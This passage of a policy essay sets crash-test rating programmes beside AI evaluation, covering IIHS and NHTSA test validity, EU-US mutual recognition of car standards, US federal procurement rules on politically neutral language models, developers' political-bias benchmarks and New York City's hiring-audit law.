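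The value of the US government's frontal test today is less certain. From 1994 to 2015, crashes about as severe as the one it simulates accounted for only 8.6 percent of severe injuries to belted occupants in frontal crashes. Most of the improvement in test results came in the programme's early years, and later changes in dummy readings have been small. The test may have achieved much of its safety benefit by 1990. If so, a five-star result still guards against bad designs but gives a buyer little help in choosing the safest new car.

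### How many lives did the ratings save?

Schumacher and colleagues estimate that improvements in response to IIHS's tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024. They first calculated each test's effectiveness, *E*, as the percentage by which deaths per registered vehicle were lower among vehicles rated good than among all others. If *F* people died in a given year, and the share of good vehicles had risen from *G*₀ to *G*₁, the number of lives saved that year is

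*F* × *E* × (*G*₁ − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*₁).

With 1,000 deaths, an effectiveness of 20 percent and a rise in the share of good vehicles from 10 to 90 percent, the formula gives about 195 lives saved. The denominator corrects for the fact that there would have been more than 1,000 deaths without the improvement.

The total depends on how much of the difference between vehicles the rating explains. Schumacher and colleagues separated belted from unbelted people and limited the comparison to vehicles with certain airbags and stability control. They did not adjust for the driver's age or sex or the vehicle's weight. For the driver-side small overlap test, they found 20 percent effectiveness for belted occupants, well above Teoh and Monfort's 12 percent. Comparing vehicles rated good with all others, instead of only those rated poor, should normally give a smaller difference. The larger figure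 may partly reflect newer technology that prevents crashes, or more careful owners.

The researchers also work for IIHS, so they were evaluating their employer's programme. NHTSA was more cautious in its 2024 report on vehicle safety, attributing a number of lives saved to ratings only for the first few years of its own test programme, because manufacturers were making other improvements at the same time. The evidence from individual crashes that the ratings measure something real is stronger than the evidence for the total number of lives they saved.

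Even so, this evidence helps a regulator judge conflicting tests in a way that the tests alone do not. It shows that the side test is strongly linked to deaths, that good and acceptable ratings on the small overlap test mean nearly the same thing, and that a regulator should not use either the government's or IIHS's frontal test to decide a question about trucks without more research.

### Cars built to European and American rules

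The mandatory standards can also conflict. A manufacturer that sells one model in both the EU and the United States may have to test and adapt it twice. Mutual recognition would avoid this by allowing cars that meet either market's rules to be sold in both. The case for it depends mainly on whether the two sets of rules make cars equally safe.

In *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2015), Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, a team led by the University of Michigan, made what they believed was the first published comparison. Cars built to EU rules seemed safer in front and side crashes, while those built to US rules seemed safer in rollovers. The EU cars' driver-side mirrors also did more to prevent lane-change crashes.

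Comparing injury rates in Europe with those in America would have been misleading, because the roads, speeds and types of crash differ. The researchers therefore built one statistical model of injury risk from European crashes and another from American ones. Each model estimated the risk from details such as the violence of the crash, the direction of impact, and the occupant's age and seat belt. They then applied both models to the same sets of crashes. Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) give these risks of serious or fatal injury in the journal version:

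| Set of crashes | Cars built to EU rules | Cars built to US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side crashes in the US | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Front and side crashes in the EU | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Rollovers in the US | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| Rollovers in the EU | 10.3% | 6.7% |

All four differences are uncertain. For front and side crashes in the US, the 95 percent range runs from 5.1 percentage points in favour of EU cars to 2.7 points in favour of US cars. On the researchers' figures, EU cars have about a 73 percent probability of being safer in those crashes, and US cars have about an 82 percent probability of being safer in American rollovers.

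A weak result like this doesn't show that the two sets of rules are equivalent. If negotiators ignored differences of up to 2 percentage points, the probability of equivalence in the US would be 59 percent for front and side crashes but only 17 percent for rollovers. Flannagan and colleagues chose 2 points as an illustration and leave the real tolerance to negotiators. Setting it is a political choice, much like deciding how close two AI benchmarks must be before a law treats them as interchangeable.

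The study, funded by a car manufacturers' association, can't show that the rules caused the differences. Drivers in one market may buy safer cars than the law requires, or the ratings may influence car design more than the rules do. The researchers also lacked the data to compare injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, where the two sets of rules differ most clearly. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, points out in its *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* that the United States has no pedestrian protection requirements. Better data on injuries inside cars would not settle whether a country should accept more danger to people outside them.

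### The 2025 promise of mutual recognition

In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States said that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars (European Commission, 2025). In effect, this would let a car qualify by passing either set of tests. A manufacturer could choose the set that was cheaper to meet, but it couldn't combine the easiest parts of each. The European Transport Safety Council objected that the EU requires automatic emergency braking, pedestrian protection tests and lane-keeping systems, while the United States does not (Euronews, 2025).

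The statement did not change the law. Argus Media's *EU holds line on car CO2 goals ahead of US talks* (2025) notes that any change to the EU's car standards would need legislation. The two sides soon disagreed about large American pickups, which enter the EU through a procedure that approves vehicles one at a time. US manufacturers complained that a proposed reform would restrict this procedure. A Commission spokesperson told WardsAuto that the reform did not contradict the joint statement and that EU approval rules would reflect mutual recognition once the two sides had agreed on it.

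The EU and US made more progress on tariffs. In May 2026, the EU's Parliament and member states agreed on regulations to remove tariffs on American industrial goods, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on implementation of EU-US trade deal* (2026). Other barriers, including differences in standards, were left for further work. In July, Kroet and Pandiello (2026) wrote in *Turnberry enters year two as EU-US trade talks move beyond tariffs* that the talks were only then moving on to these more contentious subjects.

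The American and European rules are moving further apart. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, contrasts that proposal with a new EU requirement for a camera that watches the driver. In November, committees of the European Parliament backed more safety requirements, including a system that detects children left in cars, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026). Each addition makes it harder to call the two sets of rules equivalent, even if each is a sensible response to a danger. Countries that wanted to accept one another's AI evaluations would face the same difficulty and would have less evidence about what happens in use.

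### When a buyer requires five stars

Ratings gain legal or contractual force when a public buyer requires them. In 2011, Australia's federal government began requiring five stars from the local crash-test programme for the passenger cars it bought. Such a rule is easy to write and check, and a fleet manager can apply it without understanding crash tests. But the meaning of five stars varies between programmes and over time.

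Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although the car had changed little. The programme had made its crash tests harder and begun to count technology that helps drivers avoid crashes. A contract that accepted any five-star rating would have let a buyer choose the Punto in 2016, while one that required five stars under the latest procedure would have excluded some good cars that nobody had retested. Euro NCAP partly addresses this by treating ratings as expired after six years. Expiry warns buyers that a result is old, but it doesn't mean the car has become less safe.

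IIHS's side test shows how much a revision can change. The original test struck the car with a 3,300-pound barrier at 31 mph, and the new one uses a barrier of about 4,200 pounds at 37 mph. Energy is proportional to mass and to the square of speed, so the new crash has

(4,200 / 3,300) × (37 / 31)² ≈ 1.8

times as much. According to the website Informed for Life's *Why NHTSA's 5-Star Ratings*, dozens of vehicles with a good rating on the old test were marginal or poor on the new one. A contract that asked only for "a good IIHS side rating" would have become much stricter without any change to its text.

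A requirement can also become impossible to meet when a test is retired. IIHS stopped testing roofs in 2022 because nearly every vehicle was earning a good rating. If a city had required a good roof rating, no model released later could have met the requirement, however strong its roof. Buyers can avoid these problems by naming the programme and the year of the procedure, accepting older results for a fixed period, and stating what replaces a test that ends. The same clause would suit a contract for an AI model, but with a much shorter period, because AI models and benchmarks change faster than cars do.

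### Which of these conditions AI evaluation meets

Conflicting crash tests work tolerably well side by side, partly because most of them can't keep a car off the market. The Audi A4's poor rating in 2012 embarrassed Audi, but the car had met the mandatory standards and stayed on sale. Officials didn't have to choose between the old test and the new one, and buyers could decide how much the difference mattered. AI law has less of a mandatory minimum. The EU's Code requires developers to evaluate dangerous capabilities and justify their decisions, but it sets no minimum result on any test. When two safety benchmarks conflict, a buyer therefore can't assume that a model that scores worse on one of them still meets an acceptable standard.

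Insurers, who save money when fewer people are hurt, pay for IIHS and have contributed about $600 million to it and its sister organisation. AI evaluation has independent testers too, such as NIST for face recognition and Ai2 and Epoch AI for language models, but no industry with a similar interest in preventing harm yet pays for AI testing on that scale. An AI developer can also update a model without changing its name, whereas a car's structure normally stays the same for years and anybody can buy the car and crash it. And AI still has no equivalent of the physics that connects a crash test with a real crash.

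The biggest gap is in data on harm. NHTSA keeps a record of every fatal crash on US public roads, including part of each vehicle's identification number. Researchers can use that number to find the vehicle's model and its crash-test rating. AI incident reports could similarly record the exact version of the AI model, its settings and the tools it was using. Without these details, nobody can check whether AI models with better benchmark scores cause less harm.

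The better a test predicts deaths, the less data researchers need to validate it. Suppose they compare two equally large groups of cars, one with good ratings and one with poor ones, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. They need about 30 deaths in total if the well-rated cars have a 70 percent lower death rate, but about 1,900 if the rate is only 12 percent lower. A regulator could probably gather enough evidence to validate a test for common harms such as biased hiring recommendations or false medical information. It could not do so for attacks with biological weapons, because the evidence would have to come from actual attacks.

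IIHS came up with its new test by examining serious crashes involving cars that had passed the old one and looking for what those crashes had in common. AI regulators can already do the same with incidents involving models that had passed their safety evaluations. If many of those incidents began with instructions hidden in documents, for example, testers could add an evaluation for that weakness and report the results separately.

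Published ratings are less likely to work where the buyer doesn't bear the risk. People who choose a car with a good IIHS rating are protecting themselves and their families, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to improve. Buyers gain much less from a design that is safer for pedestrians, which is one reason for the EU to require it by law. Similarly, a hospital has reason to care whether an AI model gives accurate medical advice, but much less reason to pay more for a model that is better at refusing to help strangers build weapons. That protection probably needs a legal minimum, however good the published ratings become.

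## Whether suppliers choose favourable tests: AI procurement and hiring audits

Independent organisations choose the crash tests behind car ratings, but two American rules on AI leave more of the measurement to the companies they regulate. The federal government wants the language models it buys to be truthful and politically neutral, and it relies on vendors for much of the evidence. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but largely lets employers decide whether their tools need one. A company can exploit this freedom by picking a test on which it scores well or by not testing at all, and these problems need different remedies.

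### What federal agencies ask vendors to show

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 23, 2025) allows US federal agencies to buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

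This definition is hard to test. All the order's examples of bias concern DEI, so people who disagree about DEI will probably disagree about what counts as neutral. The rule for developers also depends on intent. A benchmark can show that a model's answers lean one way, but not that anyone intended them to.

The order told the Office of Management and Budget to write guidance that avoided "over-prescription" and gave vendors latitude. In December, its director issued memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask every vendor for four things:

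- a policy on acceptable use
- a "card" that summarises the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

Cards often include benchmark scores, but the developer decides which ones. An agency that needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for the vendor's own bias tests and methods. M-26-04 suggests pairs of prompts on political topics as one method, but names no specific test and sets no pass mark. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can still lose its contract, and under the order it must then pay for removing the model.

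Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the government is relying on test results from companies that benefit from them. An earlier memorandum requires independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat that requirement. It also requires agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the main developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that xAI's model Grok gave conspiratorial and inflammatory answers, but the government kept expanding its use. A better test would not have helped if officials were unwilling to act on the result.

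Some agencies have since reserved a right to test models themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use. The first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed the government to test a model at any time with its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a later draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles". The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other civil society groups called the principles "ill-defined" and asked GSA to remove them.

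GSA's final clause, which took effect on October 19, requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias.

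The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) puts more of the work on contractors, who must test for ideological bias, check every year that the model still complies, and supply summaries on request. The department wants minimum accuracy thresholds in its solicitations but gives no figure. Its clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear whether the contractor or the government writes the tests.

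The Pentagon issued guidance in October with templates for the documents that vendors must supply. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that each part of the department may adapt the templates to the purchase. Two vendors could therefore submit different evidence of neutrality to two agencies, and neither agency could easily compare the models.

### Four ways to measure political slant

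The oldest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, asks whether the respondent agrees with 62 statements and then places the respondent on a political map. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the listed answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed when researchers forced the choice in a different way, paraphrased the prompt, or let the models reply in their own words.

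The choice of questions also affects the result. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put 1,540 questions from US opinion surveys to six leading models. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of all the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 that most divided the parties. A vendor could accurately report the first range and a critic the second. The paper also argues that such results partly reflect who the model infers is asking.

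Another method is to ask models to decide on real proposals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested 66 models on a Swiss election questionnaire and had nine leading models vote on 48 national referendums after reading official summaries. One of the nine, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to vote in 98 percent of cases in the main test. On the questionnaire, the other eight agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more.

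A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. The correlation was −0.25, but with only eight models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.55. Some models may also have learned the results of past referendums in training, which could make them look centrist if centrist parties were usually on the winning side. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98 percent of the time.

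Barmettler also found that Grok voted no on 94 percent of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. An agency that tested only for left or right bias might call Grok neutral and miss its tendency to oppose change. Some models' answers also varied with the language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages 98 percent of the time, while Mistral's model did so only 50 percent of the time.

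Researchers can also ask people what they think of a model's answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers, which users trusted more. Such ratings measure whether the public sees a model as fair, which matters to a government that wants public trust. But users may also see slant in an accurate answer that contradicts their views, so a model could improve its rating by being vaguer about facts, which would satisfy one of the order's principles at the expense of the other.

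In the fourth method, a model answers realistic requests and another model grades the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of this kind in late 2025.

### Do developers' own tests favour their own models?

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unevenly, and refusing without good reason. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than its earlier ones.

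OpenAI tested only its own models, so the results can't show whether the test favours them over competitors. The newest models, one of which also did the grading, did better than the older ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so an agency would have no obvious place to set a pass mark.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies are similarly helpful. The main score is the share of pairs that it considers even-handed:

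| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Two competitors scored higher than Claude on Anthropic's test, but the setup may still have helped Claude. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, included instructions to be even-handed in the way Anthropic describes as ideal, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic used system prompts where they were publicly available and acknowledges that they can appreciably change the results. An agency that used its own system prompt might get a different ranking.

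The grader matters less than one might fear, at least for the ranking. On a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

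With 92 percent observed agreement, a kappa of 0.55 implies chance agreement of about 82 percent, so the two graders achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Human graders agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise.

The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed pairs of replies that Claude failed, in which one reply was polite and neutral but avoided the request. The disagreement is partly about what even-handedness means. If an agency set a pass mark, its choice of grader could decide whether a model like Llama 4 passed.

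GPT-5 is among the least biased models in OpenAI's test but ranks fifth of six in Anthropic's. The results are compatible because OpenAI compared it only with older OpenAI models. But a vendor could truthfully cite only OpenAI's result.

Grok 4's results show a deeper conflict. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by the software company Promptfoo in which every leading model leaned left across 2,500 political statements and Claude Opus 4 came closest to neutral. Grok 4 scored 0.655 on a scale where 0.5 was the centre and higher scores were further left. A model can therefore write equally good essays for both sides and still choose the left-leaning answer when it has to pick one. The executive order doesn't specify whether to judge neutrality by the essays or by the chosen answers.

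These tests show that vendors can choose favourable evidence, but not that they have misused this freedom. The public can't see what most vendors submit to agencies, so nobody outside government can check whether those vendors leave out their worse results.

### What New York City's hiring law measures

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, specifies more of how bias is measured. An independent auditor must carry out the yearly bias audit, and employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using a tool to screen them for a job or promotion.

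The law's measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. That is below 0.8, the "four-fifths" threshold that US federal guidelines have used since 1978 as a rough sign of discrimination. Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They don't have to calculate it for age or disability, which other laws cover.

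Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination case.

The prescribed calculation can also miss bias. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, both groups' scores follow a bell curve, and women score a fifth of a standard deviation lower on average. About 54 percent of men and 46 percent of women score above the median, a comfortable ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, it interviews 11.7 percent of men and 8.2 percent of women, a ratio of 0.70.

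Employers also have some choice of data. An employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' records if that employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, while another's selects 400 of 1,000 in each group. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75 at the first employer but 0.875 in the combined data. Pooling can help small employers, which may have too few applicants for a reliable result, but it can also hide a problem at one company.

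The employer's most important choice, made before any audit, is whether to treat its tool as covered by the law. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to disclose that decision to anyone.

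### More avoidance than flattering audits

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 percent had published an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit might not use a tool, might use one that the law doesn't cover, or might be ignoring the law.

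Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most tools are fair, but it could also mean that employers with bad results keep them private. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 80 get good results. If all 80 publish but only five of the other 20 do, 94 percent of the published audits will show good results. The published results alone can't show how many employers withhold bad ones.

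Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, it misdirected three-quarters of their calls.

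The evidence from New York therefore suggests that employers are avoiding disclosure more than choosing flattering tests. This is unsurprising, because publishing a bad ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit, while not publishing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year's fines could in theory exceed $500,000 if the city discovered the violations.

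### Remedies and their costs

Better rules for choosing tests won't help much if employers can decide they don't need to test. New York could require every large employer to file an annual statement that lists its hiring software and explains any claim to be exempt. This would create paperwork for companies that use no such tools, but it would give inspectors a list to check. Federal agencies can more simply reject any bid without the required results.

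The most direct solution to selective testing is for the buyer to choose the test. GSA has reserved the right to do this. Running a test such as Anthropic's costs little if a model does the grading, but human graders are more expensive. If a grader needs 10 minutes to compare each pair, 1,350 pairs take 225 hours, and measuring how often graders disagree would require several of them.

If the buyer keeps its questions secret, as NIST does with its face images, vendors will struggle to challenge mistakes. Secrecy is riskier in tests for political bias, because the administration in power could write questions that favour its own views. An agency could reduce both problems by publishing its scoring rules in advance, releasing each year's questions after use, and having people from different parties review the questions.

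Advance registration would let vendors choose the test but require them to name it, along with the settings and number of runs, before seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that among large US-funded trials of heart disease treatments, 17 of 30 before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after that year, when registration had become standard. The drop is encouraging evidence for registration, though other changes may have contributed. Registration would probably do less for AI because a clinical trial takes years, while a developer can privately run a benchmark in an afternoon and register it only if the result is good. To prevent this, the buyer would need to supply new questions after registration.

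Requiring vendors to disclose every result, including those from private trial runs, would address selective reporting. The EU's Code has a similar duty for relevant safety results, and banking rules restrict the selective use of credit ratings for the same reason. But such a duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. For example, an employer that must publish every bias test may run only one. Agencies could require a minimum set of tests and let vendors disclose any others confidentially. This would reduce the risk of embarrassment, but the public couldn't check the confidential results.

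Independent testers help only if they don't depend on the company for work. New York bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer still chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

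New York could assign auditors in the same way and charge employers a standard fee. It would also need to give auditors a right to the data and pay for spot checks. For language models, even an independent tester would still need someone to specify whether neutrality means arguing both sides equally well, giving centrist answers, or seeming fair to users.
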